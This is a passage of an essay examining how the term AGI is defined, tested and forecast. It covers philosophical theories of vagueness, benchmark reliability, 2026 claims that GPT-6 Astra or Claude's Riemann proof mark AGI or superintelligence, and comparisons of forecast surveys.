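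- A system that can do 700 passes some and fails others, so it is neither true nor false that it is AGI.

The second premise is then false, because wherever we put the cut-off, some task makes the difference. But no single task makes the difference for every cut-off, which explains why nobody can name the task. Critics find it odd to accept that some task makes the difference but deny this of each particular task. They also ask where the reasonable cut-offs begin, since it seems arbitrary to allow 600 but not 599. Collins thinks the philosopher Rosanna Keefe's version of the theory fails to deal with this vagueness in the limits.

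Still, supervaluationism describes the present debate fairly well. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and says that the best systems are now inside it, since they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. If we count all those definitions as reasonable, supervaluationism implies that it is neither true nor false that such a system is AGI.

A third group of philosophers replaces true and false with *degrees of truth* from 0 to 1. Collins favours this approach, known as fuzzy logic. Suppose the statement that a system with *n* tasks is AGI is true to degree *n*/1,000, so the statement that it is *not* AGI is true to degree 1 − *n*/1,000. In a common version of fuzzy logic, an if–then statement falls short of complete truth only by the amount that its second half is less true than its first. In "If a system with 400 tasks is not AGI, neither is one with 401",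 the first half is true to degree 0.600 and the second to degree 0.599, so the whole statement is true to degree 0.999. It sounds right because it is almost completely true. But the small losses add up over 1,000 steps, and the argument goes from a complete truth to a complete falsehood.

The theory explains well why the argument is tempting, but someone has to justify the numbers. Fourati's method gave GPT-5 less than half the AGI score that the ordinary average did, and it isn't obvious that either score is the degree to which "GPT-5 is AGI" is true. Two systems may not even be comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where we may be unable to say that either is redder. We may likewise be unable to compare a model that is brilliant at mathematics but has no memory with one that remembers everything but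 can't do calculus.

Any of these theories lets us reject the absurd conclusion, but none of them tells a tester where to put the pass mark.

### Reliability

Even if people agree on a pass mark, they still have to decide how reliably a system must reach it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate.

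On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but 27 minutes at 80%. If AGI had to complete tasks that take a person four hours, this model would pass at the 50% rate but fall short by a factor of nearly nine at 80%. If the fitted curve still holds at 90%, the horizon there is about 7 minutes.

No success rate is correct for every purpose. A programmer who can check a result in a minute may accept a model that succeeds half the time, because she can run it again when it fails. A pharmacist who can't easily check a dose needs something much more reliable. Saying only that a model "can do" four-hour tasks leaves out the success rate, and whether the model qualifies depends on that rate.

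### Which human?

A definition based on human performance also has to specify which humans, since ordinary adults and experts set very different standards. Even choosing a sample doesn't fully determine the standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that "better than the average human" also leaves open the conditions of access and effort, and Majumdar points out that people differ in the tools they use.

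An organisation is a higher standard still. Suppose a long contract contains 100 mistakes. A median adult finds 20 of them, and an experienced lawyer finds 80. In a law firm, a second lawyer of equal skill also reads the contract. If the two lawyers miss mistakes independently, the second finds 80% of the 20 that the first missed, so together they find 96. A machine that finds 85 is far better than the median adult and slightly better than the expert, but worse than the firm.

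For a client, the relevant comparison may be with the firm, because clients are used to getting work that more than one person has checked. But a machine could also check its own work. A second run would find more mistakes if its errors were independent of the first run's, but a model may well overlook the same thing twice. So the people who set the standard must also decide whether several runs, or several copies working together, count as one system. As with the harness, this choice can change the verdict even when the model stays the same.

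### Contest or confusion?

Some philosophers think arguments over certain words are bound to continue. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that people can have good reasons and real evidence for their views about concepts such as art, democracy, social justice and a Christian life, even though no argument could settle the matter.

Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary championship, in a game rather like skittles, that has no season, points or judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction and others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they believe it plays best, so they are also arguing about what good play is. People who value efficient learning and people who value useful work could have a similar argument about AI.

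He listed seven conditions for a concept to be essentially contested. AGI seems to meet the first five at least roughly.

| Condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term gives credit for a valued achievement | Mostly, though some people use it neutrally or as a warning |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as learning, memory and reasoning |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes: Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts useful work first |
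| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes, as when machines that could converse turned out to lack other abilities |
| Users know that others dispute their use of the term | Usually |
| All of them accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop the achievement | Perhaps |

Gallie remarked that the variety of rankings makes such a term ambiguous at first, and that its openness to new circumstances keeps it vague. He added the last two conditions because the other five don't distinguish a real contest from confusion. The teams might wrongly believe they are all playing the same game. If so, they could end the argument by giving the different games different names.

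*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that AGI has several of these features but doesn't decide whether people who use the term share an original example. The obvious candidate is the human mind. Gallie didn't require the example to be very definite, since for democracy he accepted a loose tradition of demands and revolts against inequality. Most definitions of AGI use people as the model, but Legg and Hutter deliberately did not, and Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general at all.

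Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this denial confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. So the two sides disagree even about whether humans, the supposed original example of general intelligence, have it.

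As for the last condition, rival definitions have led researchers to build rival tests, which have exposed weaknesses that developers then worked on. This is some evidence that the competition has been useful, though Gallie warned that such competition might do more harm than good.

The dispute over AGI probably comes partly from confusion and partly from competition. An economist who wants to know about jobs and a psychologist who studies learning could use different terms. But separate terms would not satisfy two companies that both want credit for building the first AGI.

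Aguilera Briones concludes from the partial fit with Gallie's conditions that further evidence about what machines can do won't by itself end the disagreement. This is right for machines that meet some definitions and not others, because we can't use that evidence to choose a definition. But the conclusion wouldn't hold for a machine that met every serious definition, since few people would still argue about whether it was AGI, just as few argue about whether a million grains make a heap.

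### Is AGI relative and undecidable?

Majumdar tries to prove that AGI can have no absolute threshold. He defines AGI by nine requirements: breadth, adaptivity, transfer of learning, the ability to combine skills, robustness, autonomy, tool use, well-judged confidence and respect for constraints. Whether a system meets them depends on the choice of tasks and the other test conditions. The breadth requirement, for example, is that the system must reach a given score on a randomly chosen task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted failure rate.

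To prove that AGI is relative, Majumdar takes one task that a system does well and one that it does badly, and treats each in turn as the whole test. If the pass mark lies between the two scores, the system passes one test and fails the other. This shows that a verdict can depend on which tasks are chosen. But nobody would test general intelligence with a single task, and the proof doesn't show that two broad, sensible selections of tasks would give different verdicts.

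He also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI. But his proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose the definition permits failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 2%. More than 8% of the test would have to change from tasks the system can do to tasks it can't before it stopped being AGI. A tiny change is enough only if the system is already at the limit. A similar proof about robustness works only if the definition permits no failures.

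Majumdar claims that AGI is undecidable, which means that no computer program could correctly tell, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which shows that no program can examine the code of any other program and always decide correctly whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He applies the theorem to AGI by defining AGI as a property that depends only on behaviour and assuming that some systems have it and others don't.

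However, Rice's theorem covers programs in general, including those that run for ever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited time and memory. He doesn't show that the theorem still applies to them. If the test has a finite list of tasks and a time limit for each, an examiner can run the system on all of them and count the successes.

Even a valid proof of undecidability would rule out only a method that works for every possible system. There is no general method for telling whether a program will ever finish, but programmers often prove that a particular program will. So undecidability doesn't explain why people disagree about the models of 2026, and it wouldn't stop them from reaching a justified verdict on any one model.

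The number of tasks also limits what real tests can measure. Distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 11%, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 10,000 randomly chosen tasks, and GDPval has 1,320. Even if a definition sets a precise threshold, testers may therefore be unable to tell whether a system near it has passed.

Majumdar is right that a claim about AGI should state its test conditions. This is a reason to make definitions more complete, but it does not prove that a complete definition is impossible.

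### Proposals to drop the term

Togelius (2025), who has written a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, argues in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* that nobody can define AGI and that it will probably never be a useful concept. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object mainly to its role as the guiding goal of AI research. They want researchers to set more specific goals, pursue several goals and approaches at once, and involve more people in choosing them. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is no easier to measure than AGI, but it gives a reason for doing the research.

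Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, argue that AGI isn't a milestone, because adoption takes time and no threshold of capability will suddenly change AI's effects on the world. On this view, even a precise definition would not identify a day on which anything important happened. The argument is strong for effects that depend on wide adoption but weaker for dangers that a single copy of a system could pose, though Hendrycks and colleagues noted that these too could come before or after AGI.

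Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They say that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject many definitions of AGI for failing at least one of these requirements.

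The alternative proposed by Goldfeder and colleagues avoids calling human abilities general, and speed of learning is a sensible thing to measure. But they admit that they haven't defined which tasks are useful or how to judge a task's importance. They also don't say how fast is fast enough, or whether a system must exceed the average person or the best. Much the same gaps prevent definitions of AGI from giving a threshold.

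Toner prefers to name particular milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These milestones give a clearer idea of what would change and why. But another of her examples, AI that is as adaptable as humans, has a boundary as blurred as AGI's, so naming a milestone doesn't always remove the vagueness.

### The case for a vague destination

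The usual defence of the term is that people can aim for something without knowing exactly where it begins. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area, which is a clear destination from far away. A driver leaving Chicago needs to know that the Bay Area is to the west, but doesn't need to decide whether some outlying town is part of it until they get close.

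Toner largely agrees about the past. She says AGI was a helpful term when the machines people could build were far from meeting any definition of it, because it pointed away from narrow AI. Now, she says, people may think they are talking about the same thing when one means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain and is conscious.

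Irving's comparison is therefore a good defence of the term only while AI is still far from AGI. Drivers who have reached the Bay Area need a street address, and people who discuss the abilities of current systems similarly need to say what they mean. The term can still describe a company's broad ambition, but nobody can use it to determine whether the company has achieved it.

### Stipulating a line

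When people need an exact boundary, they can agree on one without claiming to have discovered it, as the law does with adulthood. In England and Wales, the age of majority was 21 until 1970, when Parliament's decision to lower it to 18 took effect. Parliament had chosen a different point in the gradual process of growing up, without any sudden change in how mature twenty-year-olds were.

Lawmakers also draw different lines for different purposes. Americans can vote at 18 but generally can't buy alcohol until 21, and neither age has to be the real beginning of adulthood. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara thought that the boundaries of vague words similarly shift with the speaker's interests. An economist and a safety inspector might therefore need different thresholds for AGI, even if they agreed about everything a system could do.

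Age also works well as a legal threshold because nobody can reach 18 early by preparing for it. A test-based threshold for AGI would be harder to protect, since developers could train their systems to pass the test without improving their other abilities.

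## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

In 2026, several academics and company executives declared that AGI already existed, although no threshold for it had general support. The academics argued for their claim in a scientific journal, where critics replied, while the executives said much less about what they meant.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with a yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist (and not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments). As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and the critical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) present it, their argument in *Nature* runs roughly as follows:

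1. A fair comparison avoids any bias towards the human way of being intelligent.
2. Alan Turing would have accepted that current systems are intelligent.
3. These systems can do many of the clever things people do, and the best of them are not limited to one kind of problem.
4. So "by reasonable standards", some current systems are generally intelligent.

The strongest part of the argument is its demand for fairness. Well-educated adults would probably fall short of full marks on the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues, so it seems unfair to require them of a machine. But the argument's third step sets a low standard, which language models had arguably met by 2023.

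The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the essay rests on the Turing test. This is a fair criticism of the second step, because the judges who mistook GPT-4.5 for a person mostly made small talk. The third step could be defended without the test, since it is based on what the systems do elsewhere.

*Turing cycles* objects instead that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. Most people have general intelligence, but no single person outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI. Even if Chen and colleagues are right about general intelligence, AGI in the charter's sense may not have arrived.

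In an account for the University of California, Erika Johnson reports that they also connect some people's refusal to accept machine intelligence with fear, which Turing called the "heads in the sand" response. Fear may explain why some people reject the conclusion, but pointing to it doesn't answer critics who give reasons.

The critics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied briefly in *Nature* and at greater length in an online essay. Their *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* says that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that people later weakened the term to mean success on benchmarks or at paid work. The history does not support this account very well, since Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about usefulness in industrial and military work.

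Quattrociocchi and colleagues' criticism of benchmarks is better. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models on the questions or on close imitations. They cite medical studies in which models remained accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that the models had not been using it. Small changes to the questions also made the models unreliable. Their other example, the chatbot Eugene Goostman's supposed pass of the Turing test in 2014, is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

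They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about what machines can do, because businesses often take years to adopt a new technology.

Finally, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that identical behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then sort new photographs, but nobody inferred that pigeons reason as we do. In a more recent experiment, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human evaluators did. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, the evaluators often withheld judgement while the models remained confident.

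The pigeon example is a version of Ned Block's point that behaviour doesn't prove intelligence. Someone who defines AGI by ability can accept that point and still ignore it. The news experiment is harder for them to ignore, because false confidence is itself a difference in behaviour and would matter to anyone relying on the ratings.

A writer for Tech Policy Press goes further and describes intelligence as an inner state that lets one weigh evidence and resolve doubt, but accepts that others may describe it differently. On that definition, a machine's answers alone could never show whether it is intelligent.

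### What Huang and Brockman said

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI uses to train its models. According to Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026), he defined AGI in 2023 as software that could pass tests approximating normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and he expected it within five years.

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered Nvidia's Jensen Huang another definition of AGI, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked whether this was possible within five to twenty years, and Huang answered, "I think it's now." Huang's next words made headlines, including Kahn's (2026) *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* The claim at least came with a definition, though an odd one, since a company's value depends on its investors as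 well as on whoever runs it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had earlier given a figure of "70 to 80%". At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He expected people to look back and date AGI to around that time, and added, "I think it might be about this model."

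When reporters pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left others to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. But in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI's launch page did not call Astra AGI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

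Huang wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang's post also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra (The Next Web, 2026). Both men profit when people believe in OpenAI's progress, which is a reason to want evidence for Huang's claim.

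AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold in September. In a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions". Anyone could have tested Huang's 2023 definition by choosing some exams, or Fridman's by letting an AI run a company, but there is no comparable way to check the September statement.

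### One model, two scores

Brockman supported his claim partly with Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit the context window.

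Under the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored above 96% at all six settings. Retaining its work evidently helped Astra more than reasoning for longer.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. However, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, which Astra did not do.

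With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it, out of a pool of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure for longer.

This is impressive evidence that the model learns efficiently, but counting actions leaves out what it had already learned in training. François Chollet's formula would include that earlier learning.

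ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra has this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a person starting a new job may have to work out what the goal should be.

### Astra against the definitions

On 10 September the AGI Society, a body linked to the annual AGI conferences, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It listed only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain.

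The AGI Society also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra helped to formalise and verify it, so the discovery is evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than of what Astra can do.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds two results closer to paid work, with 59.3% on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which requires a model to automate a multi-step workflow. Astra scored much lower on Snorkel AI's version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, so these scores should be reported with their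 test conditions.

The models did worse at physical tasks. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, with partial credit. On the laundry task, no model got any items into the washing machine.

Extending the comparison to the main definitions of AGI gives these verdicts:

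| Definition or test | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's three-party test | Not tested | The known passes are by earlier models |
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of tasks | Met | Language models met it by 2023 |
| Joscha Bach: learns better than people from less reading | Not met | Bach says today's machines still need far more text and computing power |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Not tested | Nobody can calculate the exact score, and it has no threshold |
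| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | Not met | Astra scored 62.7% under conditions an AGI should master |
| DeepMind's level 1, Emerging AGI | Met | ChatGPT was already at this level in 2023 |
| DeepMind's level 2, Competent AGI | Not tested | It needs a broad benchmark with skilled adults for comparison |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% in ten domains | Not tested | Their latest score in August was GPT-5's 57% |
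| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not tested | The results above cover some digital tasks and include no comparison with paid workers |
| Nilsson's employment test | Not met | Cleaning is one of his jobs, and Astra failed at laundry even in simulation |
| Fridman's billion-dollar company | Not tested | Huang pointed to no such trial of Astra |

Astra meets two of these definitions, but so did systems released three years earlier. People who accept a lenient definition should therefore say that AGI arrived well before September 2026, while those who prefer a demanding one have no grounds yet to say it has arrived. Brockman's best reply would be that Astra was the first model to learn ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer actions than people. That would give him a reason to pick September, but he would have to argue that this ability is what AGI means.

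### Disputes about facts and about the word

More tests would settle some of the disagreement over Astra. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone could look for such tasks. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. That is also a factual claim, but his complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark would be harder to test.

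Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another factual dispute over whether Astra's record scores owe more to heavy prompt optimisation than to general ability. Testers could rerun the benchmarks with plain instructions and see how far the scores fall.

They would need to be equally careful with failures. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robotic arms. The same model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with an improved version. The control software may also partly explain Astra's trouble with laundry.

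Other critics object to the term "AGI" itself. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because the term has no definition stable enough to judge it by. That reasoning shows only that nobody can tell whether Astra qualifies. She also asks why economic value should define general intelligence, which is a question about values that test scores can't settle.

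Marcus's position involves both kinds of dispute. He helped to write the ten-domain definition, but he answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester accuses him of raising the standard, because several of the tasks seem closer to tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Whether Astra can do the tasks is a factual question, but whether failure would disqualify it as AGI depends on which of Marcus's two standards one accepts.

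### The same dispute over superintelligence

In November the argument moved on to superintelligence. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to NDTV (2026), Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human control or understanding.

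Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on 22 November that there was still no level-5 self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person could. He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

LeCun's reply did not dispute the proof, which has held up so far. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the hypothesis was correctly stated and the proof correct. They used several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic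 researchers then cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked this version with software tools and found no errors.

Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof, however. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement historic but expects an "arduous" journey to rigorous human understanding. The institute had not then decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Claude also had human help. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

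The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Even if he is right, superintelligence would have to extend well beyond mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, in which case a model that can prove great theorems might still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

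LeCun's comparison also has weaknesses. One reader answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Others pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. The software in those cars is separate from Claude, so its limits are weak evidence of what Claude could learn to do.

Musk was impressed by the best thing an AI system had done, while LeCun gave more weight to ordinary things that no system could do. They could settle whether a particular car has reached level 5 driving automation, because the car industry has a written definition of it, but neither of them offered a definition of superintelligence.

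## What the unclear definition does to forecasts

People who disagree about what counts as AGI can also disagree about when it will arrive, even if they expect the same machines. Suppose two researchers both think that AI will be able to do any office job by 2029 and any household repair by 2045. One says AGI is about three years away and the other nearly twenty, because only the second researcher's definition requires household repairs. Many published forecasts differ because they use different definitions, but readers can't tell this from the dates alone.

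### What the forecasts predict

The website Metaculus asks its users when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will appear, and combines their predictions. About 1,800 people have answered the first question and 1,900 the second. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and the "full automation of labor". The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. It published the panel's predicted date for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

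The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. It also collects other people's predictions, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the median date that participants in 2025 predicted for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The blogger Scott Alexander gives his own dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

The last column of the table shows when each forecaster, or the median member of each group, thinks the event becomes as likely as not.

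| Forecaster | Name of the event | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | First weakly general AI system | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school maths test, and learns a video game | September 2027 |
| Participants in the AI Futures Project survey | HLMI | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and a robotics task | November 2030 |
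| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Early 2030s |
| Alexander | AGI | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts | HLMI | AI does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
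| AI Impacts | Full automation of labour | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

The dates span 71 years, but no two rows describe the same event. HLMI appears twice, with dates twelve years apart. The AI Futures Project asked only about cognitive tasks, whereas AI Impacts asked about every task and also required the machine to be cheaper than human workers. The respondents also differed, and volunteers for a forecasting exercise may expect faster progress than the average researcher. The two dates alone don't show how much each difference contributes to the twelve-year gap.

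The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80%. Together, the two figures imply a chance of roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5) that AGI arrives by 2050, so the year with even odds must be later.

The date for the Automated Coder is from January 2026. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI won't destroy the world soon"), a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, says Kokotajlo's team had earlier named 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding. The most likely year need not be the year by which the chance reaches 50%. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably happen later.

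In August the AI Futures Project said its timelines had become slightly shorter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, is a different event from the arrival of the Automated Coder, so the title doesn't show exactly how far the team has moved its date for that arrival.

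Metaculus' forecasts show how confusing the labels can be. A reader who took the labels literally would conclude that superintelligence comes before general intelligence. Metaculus users expect the first weakly general system in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after it. That gives January 2030, ten months before they expect the first general system. This calculation is rough, because different people answered each question and medians don't strictly add up.

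### One population, two questions

AI Impacts provides the clearest evidence that wording alone can change a forecast date. It asks some of its respondents about HLMI and others about full automation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") reports the results of the latest survey, which respondents answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. Manifold's *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a question on a prediction market, lists the earlier dates for full automation.

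| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Sources differ by a year over some of the earlier HLMI dates.)

The respondents to each survey came from the same population, so differences between forecasters can hardly explain gaps this large. The definitions don't justify them either. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet the researchers put it decades later in all four surveys.

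AI Impacts' definition covers machines that *could* be built, whether or not anyone uses them, so deployment doesn't explain the gap, although Sarma and colleagues give it as a reason. According to Portfolio, the survey team says the reason for such a large gap is unclear, though the definitions and the way the team asked the questions may have contributed. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of things a computer might do at a desk, while "every occupation" makes them picture a nurse or a judge. If so, many respondents were not forecasting the event that AI Impacts had defined.

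Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event has a given chance of happening, and others for the chance that it happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes can shift the forecast date by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

Analysts then turn the answers into one date by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and combining the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 45% and 20%. The average is 53%, which puts the date when HLMI reaches even odds before 2040, but the median is 45%, which puts it after 2040.

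The latest survey also has ordinary weaknesses. AI Impacts sent invitations to researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. It drew the names from six leading conferences and journals, where the big AI companies now publish less, so those companies' staff are probably underrepresented. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and AI had improved a great deal by then.

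### Disagreements that remain

Forecasters can disagree even under one definition. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about the biggest risk of AI") reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

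Some of this may still be a dispute about words, since "wide range" and "well-trained" are vague. But the researchers also disagreed about the technology, and a better definition would not settle that. Just over half said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% said that current methods were enough.

### Four tests for weakly general AI

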